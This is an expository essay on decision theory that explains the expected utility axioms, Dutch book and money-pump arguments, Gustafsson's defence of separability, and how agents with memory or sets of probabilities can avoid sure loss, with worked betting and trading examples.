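# Dutch books, money pumps and internal state: how an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility

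## Preferences, expected utility and sure loss

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose given what it wants and believes. The standard account is expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a number, its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent should choose the option with the highest total. Hardly anyone consults such numbers when choosing, so the theory needs a defence. In one of the oldest, defenders argue that an agent whose choices do not fit the theory will accept a series of deals that each look fine to it but together leave it poorer with nothing in return. Philosophers call such a series a Dutch book when the deals are bets and a money pump when they are trades. Both arguments usually assume that an agent's past makes no difference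 to how it should choose now.

### Preferences and lotteries

Gustafsson's short book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which uses the threat of exploitation to defend expected utility theory, defines its terms from one relation, "at least as preferred as", written ≿. An agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not, and is indifferent between them (X ∼ Y) when both hold. When neither holds, the agent neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

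A gap is easy to confuse with indifference, since in both cases the agent might take either option, but adding a small reward to one option distinguishes them. Someone indifferent between two identical tins of soup will take whichever one comes with a penny. Someone torn between caring for their mother and fighting for their country (Sartre's example) will still be torn if the army raises its pay by a penny. According to Gustafsson, the idea of a gap would have no practical content without this insensitivity to small changes, since a gap that a penny could always settle might as well be called indifference.

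Most options carry some risk, so the theory is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome, and a sure thing is a lottery with only one possible outcome. A final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares how it got an apple, the description must include that as well as the apple.

### Four axioms and a theorem

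In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four conditions ranks those lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

*Completeness* requires that for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. Someone with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange violates it. Completeness is the least widely accepted of the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not demand it, and most decision theorists ask only that an agent could fill in its gaps without violating the requirements that rationality does impose.

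*Transitivity* requires that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, and so is indifferent within each pair. But the drinker can tell one lump from three and prefers three, which violates transitivity.

*Independence* requires that mixing the same third lottery into two options, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. Formally, if X ≻ Y, then a lottery with probability p of X and 1 − p of Z is strictly preferred to one with probability p of Y and 1 − p of Z, for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million. If it then has only a two-thirds chance of receiving the option it picks, and otherwise gets nothing, its choice is between a two-thirds chance of $1 million and a one-third chance of $3 million.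 An agent that now switches to the $3 million option violates independence, though the switch is tempting.

*Continuity* requires that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse, where both mixtures give X and Z positive probability. Someone violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of sudden death for the sake of the second bar.

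The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is then the following. Take an agent's preferences over all lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. They satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome o a real number u(o), such that for all lotteries L and M:

L ≿ M if and only if Σ L(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ M(o) · u(o)

Here L(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery L, and each sum runs over all outcomes. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

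The proof constructs the utilities by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists. Independence then allows us to replace each outcome inside a larger lottery with its matching gamble, so that every lottery reduces to a single chance of the best outcome.

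Suppose the outcomes are $10,000, $1,000 and nothing, and the agent is indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 30% chance of $10,000. If u($10,000) = 1 and u($0) = 0, then u($1,000) = 0.3. This agent will choose a sure $1,000 over a 20% chance of $10,000, even though the gamble pays $2,000 on average. The choice maximises expected utility but not expected money, because u already reflects the agent's caution about money.

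The theorem gives the exact conditions under which an agent's preferences can be represented as if the agent were maximising the average of some number, whether or not the agent actually computes that number. It involves no exploiter, trades, sequence of choices or losses, so a person could violate all four axioms and still become rich without contradicting it. Showing that an agent who violates an axiom will lose money requires a further argument, which Dutch books and money pumps are supposed to provide.

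### A Dutch book on the weather

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's probabilities are objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, though many later theorists read them as degrees of belief. Dutch books concern degrees of belief, which are usually treated as prices. In an example from the philosopher Alan Hajek, someone who is 50% confident that a coin will land heads values a ticket that pays $1 on heads at 50 cents. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent finds individually acceptable at its own prices but that together lose it money whatever happens.

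Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets.

| | If it rains | If it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss on the rain ticket | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Gain or loss on the no-rain ticket | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Both tickets together | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The agent pays $1.20 to receive $1.00, even though it considers each ticket a fair bet. At 60% confidence in rain, the first ticket has an expected gain of 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.4 × $0.60, which is zero, and the second works out the same way. The agent loses because its two degrees of belief add up to 1.2, when the probabilities of rain and no rain have to add up to 1. An agent that priced each ticket at 40 cents would also lose, because the bookmaker would buy both for 80 cents and collect a dollar.

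More generally, if an agent's betting prices break any of the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* pairs this result with its converse, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955. If the bets are suitably restricted (to a finite number, for example), prices that obey the axioms never allow such a set. Without the converse, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to obey the axioms, because obeying them might not prevent it.

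If the agent sells both of its 60-cent tickets instead of buying them, it takes in $1.20 and pays out $1.00. Hajek calls the mirror-image argument, in which incoherent agents are guaranteed a profit, a "Czech Book". He repairs the Dutch book argument by assuming that the agent accepts every bet it regards as fair or favourable, which is a strong assumption about behaviour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent can always prevent a loss by refusing to bet, so "sure loss" can only mean a loss if the bets go ahead. The Dutch book therefore establishes that the agent's prices leave it vulnerable, not that it will lose money.

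### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

A money pump exploits inconsistent preferences, much as a Dutch book exploits inconsistent degrees of belief. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can start with A, trade each time for something it prefers, pay a small fee along the way, and end up with A again but less money.

In Gustafsson's version of the argument, an agent who breaks some rule but is otherwise rational must, in some possible situation, end up paying for what it could have kept for free. The agent must also know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. The situation can be unlikely, because Gustafsson holds that an agent's rationality should not depend on whom it happens to meet. It is therefore no defence that nobody actually runs money pumps.

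Some money pumps are forcing, which means the agent's preferences require it to take every step. The cyclic agent faces a forcing pump if it judges each offer on its own, because refusing any of the trades would mean keeping something it likes less.

A non-forcing pump can exploit an agent that has an apple and a preferential gap between apples and oranges. The gap remains when a small fee is added, so the agent does not rank an orange against an apple less a penny either. Someone offers it an orange for the apple, then offers the apple back for the orange and a penny. The agent never gives up something it prefers to what it gets, but if it makes both swaps, it ends up with its original apple and one penny less.

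But it need not make both. It might keep the orange, in which case the would-be exploiter has only exchanged one fruit for another. Gustafsson concedes that non-forcing pumps are implausible as exploitation schemes for this reason, and he then constructs a forcing pump against incomplete preferences, which requires further assumptions. A forcing pump reveals a fault in the preferences themselves, whereas preferences open to a non-forcing pump merely fail to keep the agent safe, and some other rule that the agent follows when its preferences don't settle a choice might protect it.

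### Losing for certain, and failing to gain

An agent suffers a sure loss if, after a series of offers, it ends up with something it ranks below what it could have kept by declining them all. It misses a sure gain if it ends up with something it ranks below what another available sequence of choices would certainly have given it.

An agent can miss a sure gain without suffering a sure loss. Suppose an agent has a pear and prefers apples to pears and more money to less. One stall offers an apple for the pear, and the next offers an apple and a dollar. If the agent knows about both offers and trades at the first stall, it misses a sure gain of a dollar. But nobody has exploited it, and it now has an apple, which it prefers to the pear it started with. It would have suffered a sure loss if it had ended up with the same pear and a dollar less.

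Every sure loss is also a missed sure gain, because the agent could have refused all the offers. The reverse does not hold, as the example of the stalls shows. Avoiding sure loss is therefore the weaker requirement, and it can be very weak, since an agent can meet it by refusing every offer. Such an agent is inexploitable, meaning that its own choices never lead it into a sure loss, but it may keep a pear forever while preferring an apple. Anyone who wants to derive expected utility theory from the badness of being exploited has to assume that the agent acts on its preferences at least some of the time, and whether the derivation works depends heavily on when the agent does so.

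Gustafsson argues against the stronger demand that a rational agent take every sure gain. In Gustafsson's example, an agent faces an endless series of offers, each adding a little money to what it holds. It can stop at any point and keep what it has, but if it never stops, it must hand everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever it stops, stopping one offer later would certainly have paid more. Any agent that likes money will therefore miss a sure gain, even if its preferences fit expected utility theory exactly. Gustafsson concludes that money-pump arguments should count only exploitation as a sign of irrationality. That seems right for endless series. When the number of offers is finite, however, the agent could have avoided missing a sure gain, so missing one is at least a drawback to weigh against its safety from exploitation.

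The weaker demand falls slightly short of establishing expected utility theory, because Gustafsson finds no true money pump against violations of continuity, such as the candy-bar eater's refusal to run any risk of death. He cites a rule that ranks lotteries by the chance of the worst outcome and considers the next worst only to break ties. This rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity, and no money pump can lead an agent who follows it into a sure loss. At most, an exploiter can charge the agent a fixed fee to remove an arbitrarily small risk. Gustafsson thinks paying such fees is irrational too, but he allows that the principle behind this verdict may be less plausible than the ban on outright exploitation.

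He does claim proper money pumps for the remaining axioms, completeness, transitivity and independence. Those pumps rest on the assumption that an agent's next choice should not depend on what it has already done or given up. Must an agent that does take its past into account still maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation?

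## The money pump step by step, and where memory would stop it

The cyclic money pump dates from 1955, when Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes invented a Mr S. choosing between academic jobs. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. In Levy's retelling (*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, 2014), the head of department charges Mr S. $25 for each move to a job he prefers, and there is always another job he prefers.

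Preferences like these can be reasonable. Suppose the coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference a single lump of sugar makes would also mildly prefer to eat less sugar. The drinker then prefers one lump to two and two to three, but still prefers three to one for the taste.

### One trade at a time

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A, and an exploiter offers it three trades at 1 cent each.

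| The agent holds | The exploiter offers | Why the agent accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | It prefers C to A | 1 cent |
| C | B | It prefers B to C | 2 cents |
| B | A | It prefers A to B | 3 cents |

The agent now has A again and is 3 cents poorer. If nothing about the agent has changed, the exploiter can start over, and a hundred cycles will cost the agent $3. The pump works only if the agent is willing to pay for what it prefers, so Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y would give up some small amount to have X instead. In this example, that amount is more than a cent, however much the agent has already spent.

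The trade from A to C leaves the agent better off by its own ranking, even after the fee. The trade from C to B leaves it worse off than when it started, since it prefers A to B and has spent 2 cents. The trade from B to A returns it to A, and here the agent must choose as if the earlier trades had not happened. It judges A to be worth a cent more than B, and ignores that it had A two trades ago without paying a fee.

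But remembering that fact, or even every trade, would not help unless the memory changed the agent's choice. When the exploiter offers A back, the agent has to choose between A at a total cost of 3 cents and B at a total cost of 2, and it prefers A, so it pays the extra cent.

### Agents with state

Formally, an agent with state consists of four things:

- a set S of possible internal states
- a starting state s₀ in S
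- a choice rule c, which gives the agent's choice c(s, o) for each state s and offer o
- an update rule d, which gives the agent's next state d(s, o, x) after it meets offer o in state s and chooses x

An offer here is a list of the options now open, together with whatever the agent knows about later offers. Which option the agent already holds is a fact about its past, so it belongs in the agent's state rather than in the list.

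An agent is stateless when S has only one member. It then makes the same choice whenever it meets the same offer. An agent with many states also does this if its choice rule ignores them.

Now suppose the agent keeps a ledger of everything it has held, and accepts a trade only if it prefers the new option and that option is not already in the ledger. Its state is the ledger plus its current holding. The ledger starts as {A}. The agent trades A for C, then C for B, and the ledger grows to {A, B, C}. When the exploiter offers A, the agent refuses.

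The ledger caps the agent's losses. With n options and a fee of f per trade, the agent can acquire each option other than its first only once, so it never pays more than (n − 1)f, which here is 2 cents. (The ledger has to count "A, but 3 cents poorer" as A. An agent that treated it as something new would go on paying.)

But the agent has stopped at B, 2 cents poorer, and it prefers A to B, so it has still suffered a sure loss. By its own ranking, it is even worse off than the stateless agent after one lap, which has paid 3 cents but holds A. Keeping the ledger helps only if the exploiter would otherwise have continued past one lap.

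The agent does better with a shorter record. Suppose it remembers only what it started with, and accepts a trade only if it prefers the new option, fees included, both to its current holding and to its starting one. It trades A for C, which it prefers to A even after paying a cent. It then refuses B and keeps C, because B with 2 cents in total fees ranks below A. No series of such trades can end in a sure loss, because the agent never holds anything it ranks below its starting point.

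Internal state therefore helps only if it records the right information, and the starting point is not always enough. If three other options formed a cycle and were all much better than A, an exploiter could keep charging this agent to trade around the cycle until the fees had taken nearly everything it gained by leaving A. To prevent this, the agent would also have to remember the options it had given up.

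### Memory and foresight

An agent can also stop the simple pump with foresight, which is easy to confuse with memory. The philosopher Frederic Schick gave the standard reply to the pump in 1986. In Levy's version, Mr S. makes two trades, begins to "get the drift" and refuses to go on, which takes memory. In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (Gustafsson 2024), the agent instead works out before the first trade what it would do later, which takes no memory. In the formal definition, memory enters through the state s and foresight through the offer o, and an agent can have either without the other.

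Decision theorists distinguish several ways an agent can handle a series of choices it knows in advance. The agent in the table chooses *myopically*, treating each offer as if it were the last. A *naive* agent picks a good plan from those available and takes the first step without asking whether it will later abandon the plan. A *sophisticated* agent uses backward induction. It predicts what it would choose at the end of the series, uses that prediction to decide what it would choose one step earlier, and so works back to the present. A *resolute* agent adopts a plan and carries it out even where it would have chosen differently without the plan.

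A naive agent with cyclic preferences has trouble even picking a plan, because for every outcome there is another it prefers. Gustafsson considers a more tolerant rule, which rejects an outcome only if some other available outcome ranks above both it and everything it ranks above. The rule excludes ending with A at a cost of 3 cents, because A for free is better and also ranks above B, the only outcome that A at 3 cents ranks above. But B remains acceptable, so the agent may set out for B, intending to stop there. Once it has B, free A is no longer available and the rule favours A at 3 cents, so the agent pays for A even though it never planned to.

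The sophisticated agent uses backward induction, starting with the last trade. If it held B, it would pay to return to A, so trading C for B would leave it with A and 3 cents poorer. It would rather have C and be 1 cent poorer, so it knows it would stop at C. Since it prefers C to A, it makes the first trade and no other. This reasoning depends only on what lies ahead, so the agent escapes the simple pump without any internal state.

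The agent does miss a sure gain, because B at 2 cents was available and ranks above C at 1 cent. But an agent with this cycle prefers some other result to every possible result, so it would have missed something it preferred however it chose. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that this is the real fault in cyclic preferences and that the exploiter only adds drama. If Mr S. must choose once among all three jobs, he will prefer another job to whichever he picks, and memory cannot help him because there is no earlier choice to remember. Levy replies that preferences between pairs of options do not settle what someone prefers among three. Mr S. could pick at random, or take the wider choice into account, and be perfectly content. That might spare him dissatisfaction, but only because he no longer lets his preferences between pairs decide.

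### Pumps that work on agents with foresight

The simple pump fails against a sophisticated agent because a refusal ends the offers. Once the agent holds C, it can turn down B and keep C. *Money pump with foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) removes this option by making the exploiter persistent. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) describes a slightly simplified version. The exploiter makes three offers in all and repeats any offer the agent refuses. Only the trade from B to A costs money. Let A⁻ be A with a little less money, such that the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. The agent can then work backwards as follows.

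| Offers left | The agent holds | Final result if it accepts | Final result if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | A | Accept |
| 1 | C | B | C | Accept |
| 1 | B | A⁻ | B | Accept |
| 2 | A | B | C | Accept |
| 2 | C | A⁻ | B | Accept |
| 3 | A | A⁻ | B | Accept |

With three offers left, the agent sees that accepting will eventually give it A⁻ and refusing will give it B. It prefers A⁻, so it makes all three trades and pays for something it could have kept for free.

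This reasoning is weak because it assumes the agent will trust itself to choose well even after a mistake. According to the table, an agent that still holds A with two offers left has already made a mistake, since it should have accepted C. If it remembers that mistake, it has some reason to doubt its later choices. Gustafsson shows that such doubts can undo the pump. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted the first offer, it would go on to blunder and end up with C. It then does better to refuse and end up with B. Its expectation is consistent, since accepting the first offer would already have been a mistake.

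Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem by reversing the order of the offers. In their "upfront" pump, the agent again starts with A. The exploiter first offers to let it keep A for a small fee, with no further trades. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the series. At the last offer, the agent would take C, since it prefers C to A. At the second offer, it would take B, since refusing would lead to C and it prefers B to C. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between A minus the fee (A⁻) and B. It prefers A⁻, so it pays to keep what it already has.

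This argument does not assume that the agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose the agent could reach the last offer by choosing rationally. It would expect to take C there, so it should already have accepted B. Rational choices therefore cannot lead to the last offer. Now suppose the agent could rationally refuse to pay the fee. It would then take B, which it likes less than A⁻, so refusing is not rational.

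The loss can be large. If the agent always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even when the preferred item costs a cent more, the exploiter can draw up a list of about a hundred million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before. Reasoning backward from the last offer, the agent finds that every offer is better than what it would get by refusing. It therefore accepts the first offer and pays $1,000,000.02 to keep A.

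Oddly, a myopic agent would lose nothing. It would refuse to pay for something it already had, refuse B because it prefers A, and end up with C. The sophisticated agent pays only because it foresees what it would do later. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible at that point, since the agent cannot make its later self keep A. He is criticising the agent's preferences, which are the reason it cannot count on keeping A.

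The agent loses at its first choice, when it has no past to remember, so memory would have to help through foresight. An agent that refuses anything it ranks below its starting point would turn down B and go on to take C. If it can predict this, it has no reason to pay the fee. A resolute agent could instead plan to refuse everything and keep A. Under the formal definition, its plan is a state, which it sets at the start and consults at each offer. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but he denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks the rationality of actions should be judged choice by choice and not over the whole series.

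### Gustafsson's case for separability

Backward induction treats each later choice as if nothing had come before it. This assumption is called separability. Gustafsson defines it as the principle that an option's rational status does not depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. He assumes it for most of the book. Near the end, he defends it using four premises and rejects six accounts of resolute choice.

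1. Outcomes already include everything the agent cares about, so its preferences among those still open to it leave out nothing that matters to it.
2. It is irrational to choose something when, all things considered, one prefers an alternative at the moment of choice.
3. It is irrational to care, for its own sake, about options one has lost or plans one once made.
4. An agent that escapes a pump by changing its preferences, or by removing its own options, has not shown that its original preferences were safe.

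Premises 1 and 2 rule out the simplest kind of resoluteness, in which an agent sticks to its plan against its own preference. In the upfront pump, this agent keeps A at the last offer although it prefers C. It might defend this by saying that without the plan it would have paid the fee. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it. At the last offer the alternative to A is C, which the agent prefers, rather than A⁻.

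Perhaps the agent prefers to stick to its plans, or not to be money-pumped. If so, premise 1 requires the outcomes to include whether it did and whether it was. At the end of the simple pump it would be choosing between "B, without having been pumped" and "A⁻, having been pumped", and it might well prefer the former. Premise 3 is meant to exclude this preference. By that stage the agent can no longer have A for free, so Gustafsson regards the loss of A as a sunk cost, like the price of a ticket already bought.

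Gustafsson has a further reason to limit what agents may care about. If every difference in history could make for a different outcome, no series of choices could count against an agent's preferences, because a finer description of the outcomes would always remove the conflict. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He admits that this goes beyond a purely formal decision theory, which would let agents care about whatever they like.

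Premise 3 is harder to apply to the upfront pump, because the agent has not yet lost anything when it considers the fee. Gustafsson replies that once the agent has refused the fee, the exploiter can no longer pump it. A dislike of being pumped would then make no difference to the agent's later choices, so it would still take B. The agent already knows that it will not keep A, and should treat A as lost from the start.

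Premise 4 deals with agents that change themselves. An agent might revise its preferences when it adopts a plan, so that C no longer tempts it. But if it has to give up its cyclic preferences to be safe, Gustafsson counts that as a success for the argument. The agent might instead make itself unable to deviate, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. But the original problem did not include that option, and an exploiter could charge a high price for it. In Gustafsson's sixth account, the agent follows its plan only as long as it does not prefer to deviate. This does not protect an agent with cyclic preferences, which strictly prefers to deviate, but it matters a good deal for agents with incomplete preferences.

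### Does the defence assume too much?

In the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a reader of Gustafsson's book complains that separability leaves agents with no memory. The reader proposes that an agent look at the whole decision tree, rule out every ending in which someone has pumped it, and stick to a plan that leads to one of the others. But an agent can satisfy separability and have a perfect memory, as long as its memory doesn't affect its choices. In online comments about incomplete preferences, Gustafsson says that his objection has nothing to do with how well the agent remembers, and that he thinks an option it could have chosen earlier gives it no reason to reject anything now.

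A more serious objection, from a set of undated personal notes titled *On Money-Pump Arguments*, is that Gustafsson's whole chain of arguments depends on separability, including his replies on foresight and resoluteness, so anyone who rejects the principle can reject all of it. That is right about the pumps, and Gustafsson is open about it. The objection is less fair to his defence of separability, which rests on claims about preference and sunk costs that one could accept without considering decision trees.

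Still, a history-dependent agent has little reason to grant premise 3. It treats what it gave up as a reason for choosing one way or another, and premise 3 is just the claim that this is irrational. Gustafsson supports the premise mainly by asking why anyone at the end of a pump would care about what they could have had. The agent can reply that caring about this lets it keep its money. The comparison with sunk costs is also weaker than it looks, because someone who sits through a bad film after paying for the ticket gains nothing by it, whereas an agent that consults its past in a pump can avoid a loss. Gustafsson would say that this benefit belongs to the plan as a whole and gives the agent no reason to follow the plan when the later choice comes. So the disagreement is about whether a reason for adopting a plan is also a reason for carrying it out.

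The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose objection Gustafsson discusses in a note, argues that money-pump arguments rely on two different standards of success. Backward induction makes sense if the agent aims at each moment for the best of the options still open. Criticising the agent for paying for something it could have kept makes sense if we judge it by the options open at the start. Gustafsson replies that agents can be held to both standards, because the two never conflict for an agent that maximises expected utility, and an agent that has to violate one of them is irrational for that reason. But this reply works only if both standards are binding. A resolute agent does well by the second standard and avoids exploitation. To show that it is irrational, Gustafsson needs an independent argument for judging each choice only by the options still open, so his case still depends on premise 3.

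In his comments on incomplete preferences, Gustafsson also points out that the threat of money pumps cannot by itself justify a policy of consulting the past, since an agent could equally avoid them by completing its preferences. That seems right, but if either policy prevents exploitation, the threat also cannot by itself show that an agent should complete its preferences.

Giving up separability makes decision problems harder to solve in practice. An agent with separable preferences can work backwards from the end of a problem, keeping only the best option at each point. This is called dynamic programming. If the agent gives up separability, an option that looks inferior at a late stage may belong to the best overall plan, so the agent may have to compare whole plans. For example, with five choices between two options and a coin toss after each choice but the last, an agent working backwards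 has 341 choice points to consider, but there are more than two billion complete plans. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, accepts that dynamic programming is no longer valid once an agent abandons separability, as Mark Machina and Edward McClennen had suggested it should. He interprets resolute choice as cooperation between the decision maker's successive selves, and proposes ways of implementing it that prevent money pumps and remain computationally tractable.

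## Dutch books against an agent that keeps track of its bets

Gustafsson's separability principle is about trades, and Dutch books rely on a similar assumption about bets. In the rain example, the agent pays the bookmaker 60 cents for the second ticket as if it had not just bought the first.

Let q(X) be the agent's price for a ticket that pays $1 if X is true, and suppose the agent will buy or sell any such ticket at that price. According to the Dutch book theorem, some finite set of bets will lose the agent money for certain if q breaks any of these rules:

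- No price is negative.
- A ticket on something certain costs $1.
- If X and Y cannot both be true, then q(X or Y) = q(X) + q(Y).

For each rule, the proof constructs a book against an agent that breaks it. An agent with a negative price pays people to take tickets on which it may owe them a dollar. An agent that prices a ticket certain to pay $1 above $1 buys it at a loss, and one that prices it below $1 sells it at a loss. If q(X) + q(Y) is greater than q(X or Y), the bookmaker sells the agent tickets on X and on Y, and buys a ticket on "X or Y" from it. The agent then collects a dollar exactly when it owes one, so the payouts cancel and it loses the difference in price. If q(X) + q(Y) is smaller, the bookmaker reverses all three bets.

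The converse theorem is that if q obeys all three rules, no finite set of bets at those prices loses for certain. We can then treat q as a probability. A ticket on X costs q(X) and pays q(X) on average, so buying or selling it has an expected gain of zero. The expected gain from several bets is the sum of their expected gains, which is also zero. But a set of bets that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain.

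### One price, and one bet at a time

The theorem assumes that the agent buys and sells a bet at the same price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces this assumption to the interpretation of belief behind Dutch books, which defines someone's degree of belief in X as the price at which they would be equally happy to take either side of a bet on X.

The theorem also assumes that the agent values a set of bets at the sum of what it would pay for each bet alone. Philosophers call this the package principle. Schick rejected it in the same 1986 article in which he replied to the money pump. He argued that someone who already holds some bets need not value the next one as if they held none.

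Dropping the first assumption requires no internal state. An agent can buy at 40 cents and sell at 60 cents every time, whatever has happened to it. The package principle does concern state when the bets arrive one after another, because the bets the agent already holds are part of what it carries from its past. (If someone offers all the bets at once, the agent can value them as a bundle without remembering anything.)

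Suppose the agent from the rain example now takes into account the tickets it already holds. It still values either a rain ticket or a no-rain ticket alone at 60 cents, but it values the pair at $1, because the pair always pays $1. It will therefore pay 60 cents for whichever ticket it is offered first and only 40 cents for the other, so the bookmaker can no longer sell it the pair for $1.20.

This works for any number of bets. Suppose the agent never pays more for a bet than the bet adds to the value of its whole position, and never sells one for less than the value its position loses. Then its total spending cannot exceed the value it puts on its final position. If it also never values a position above the most that position could pay, it gets its money back in at least one case, so it cannot suffer a sure loss. This holds no matter how much its prices for single tickets break the third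 rule.

Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who thought an agent open to a Dutch book is irrational whether or not it risks meeting a bookmaker, because it has contradictory opinions about the expected value of a single transaction. The original agent has such opinions, since it values the same pair of tickets at $1.20 or $1 depending on how it adds them up. The reformed agent always values the pair at $1. But its price for a no-rain ticket now depends on whether it holds a rain ticket, although the chance of rain does not, so we can no longer infer its degree of belief from its price. Anyone who defines degrees of belief as prices needs the package principle for the definition to work, so they cannot use the resulting Dutch book to show that rejecting the principle is irrational.

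### An agent with two prices

An agent can instead keep the package principle and have separate prices for buying and selling bets. This is natural when it has little evidence. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why the probability that the next object is toothpaste should be 54% rather than 18% or 91%, and many philosophers think the evidence does not support any exact figure.

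They represent such an opinion by a set of probabilities. Suppose the agent's set contains every probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.6, and that it accepts a bet only if the expected gain is zero or more under every probability in the set. It will pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, because at any higher price the lowest probability gives an expected loss. It will sell the ticket for no less than 60 cents, because at any lower price the highest probability gives an expected loss. Between 40 and 60 cents, it neither buys nor sells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent with a single probability can never abstain like this. If one side of a bet has an expected gain of e, the other side has −e, so at least one side is always acceptable.

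No bookmaker can make a book against the cautious agent. The proof goes as follows.

1. Pick any probability p in the agent's set.
2. The agent accepted each of its bets, so each has an expected gain of at least zero under p.
3. The expected gain of all the bets together is the sum of these, so it is also at least zero.
4. If the bets together lost money in every case, their expected gain under p would be negative, which contradicts step 3.

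Since p was chosen arbitrarily, the agent does not need to know which probability protects it. It also does not need to remember its bets, because the same p works for all of them as long as the set does not change. The agent therefore cannot suffer a sure loss, even though it is stateless and lacks the single probability that expected utility theory normally requires.

### Elga's two bets

Elga objects to sets of probabilities because an agent who uses them can miss a sure gain. He imagines someone offering the agent two bets on a proposition H, one immediately after the other.

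| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain if H has probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$10 | +$15 | $15 − $25p |
| Bet 2 | +$15 | −$10 | $25p − $10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | $5 |

The agent knows about both offers from the start, cares only about money and values every dollar equally. It learns nothing about H between the bets. Suppose its set of probabilities for H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. As the probability rises across this range, the expected gain from bet 1 falls from $12.50 to −$5, while the expected gain from bet 2 rises from −$7.50 to $10. The cautious agent refuses each bet because some probability in its set gives an expected loss. It therefore gains nothing, although accepting both bets would have guaranteed it $5.

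An agent with a single probability p would never reject both bets, because bet 1 is favourable if p is below 0.6, bet 2 is favourable if p is above 0.4, and every number satisfies at least one of these conditions. It need not take both bets, however. At p = 0.8, bet 2 alone has an expected gain of $10, which is more than the certain $5 from taking both.

An agent that refuses both bets does not suffer a sure loss, since it keeps everything it had. Elga still finds the refusal plainly irrational, though he admits he has no further argument for this. Isaac Levi, one of the main advocates of sets of probabilities, had already considered a similar case and accepted that an agent could rationally refuse both bets. He thought it too rigid to demand that someone base both choices on the same probability.

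Elga's challenge is to find a rule that forbids refusing both bets but leaves the agent some freedom when it is offered only one. He rejects the simplest candidate, which is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of its range. An agent with a range from 0.1 to 0.8 for H would then have to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, but if the evidence is too thin for an exact probability, it is presumably too thin for an exact price. Worse, the rule can lead an agent into a guaranteed loss. If an agent has no idea which of three horses will win a race, so that its probability for each runs from 0 to 1, it will pay 50 cents for a one-dollar ticket on each horse. It will then have spent $1.50 on tickets that are certain to return only $1.

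### Remembering a refusal

Elga also considers a repair that uses memory. Each time the agent acts, it discards every probability under which the action was a mistake. Refusing bet 1 makes sense only if H has probability at least 0.6, so an agent that refuses it keeps the range from 0.6 to 0.8. Bet 2 then has an expected gain between $5 and $10, so the agent must take it. If the agent takes bet 1 instead, it keeps the range from 0.1 to 0.6, under which bet 2 is optional. The agent may therefore take either bet or both, but it cannot refuse both. An agent offered only bet 2 still has its full range and may take or refuse the bet.

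Under the formal definition, the agent's state is the set of probabilities it has left, and its update rule shrinks that set after each choice. This makes its choices path-dependent. For example, it may refuse bet 2 if it hasn't been offered bet 1, but not if it has just refused bet 1.

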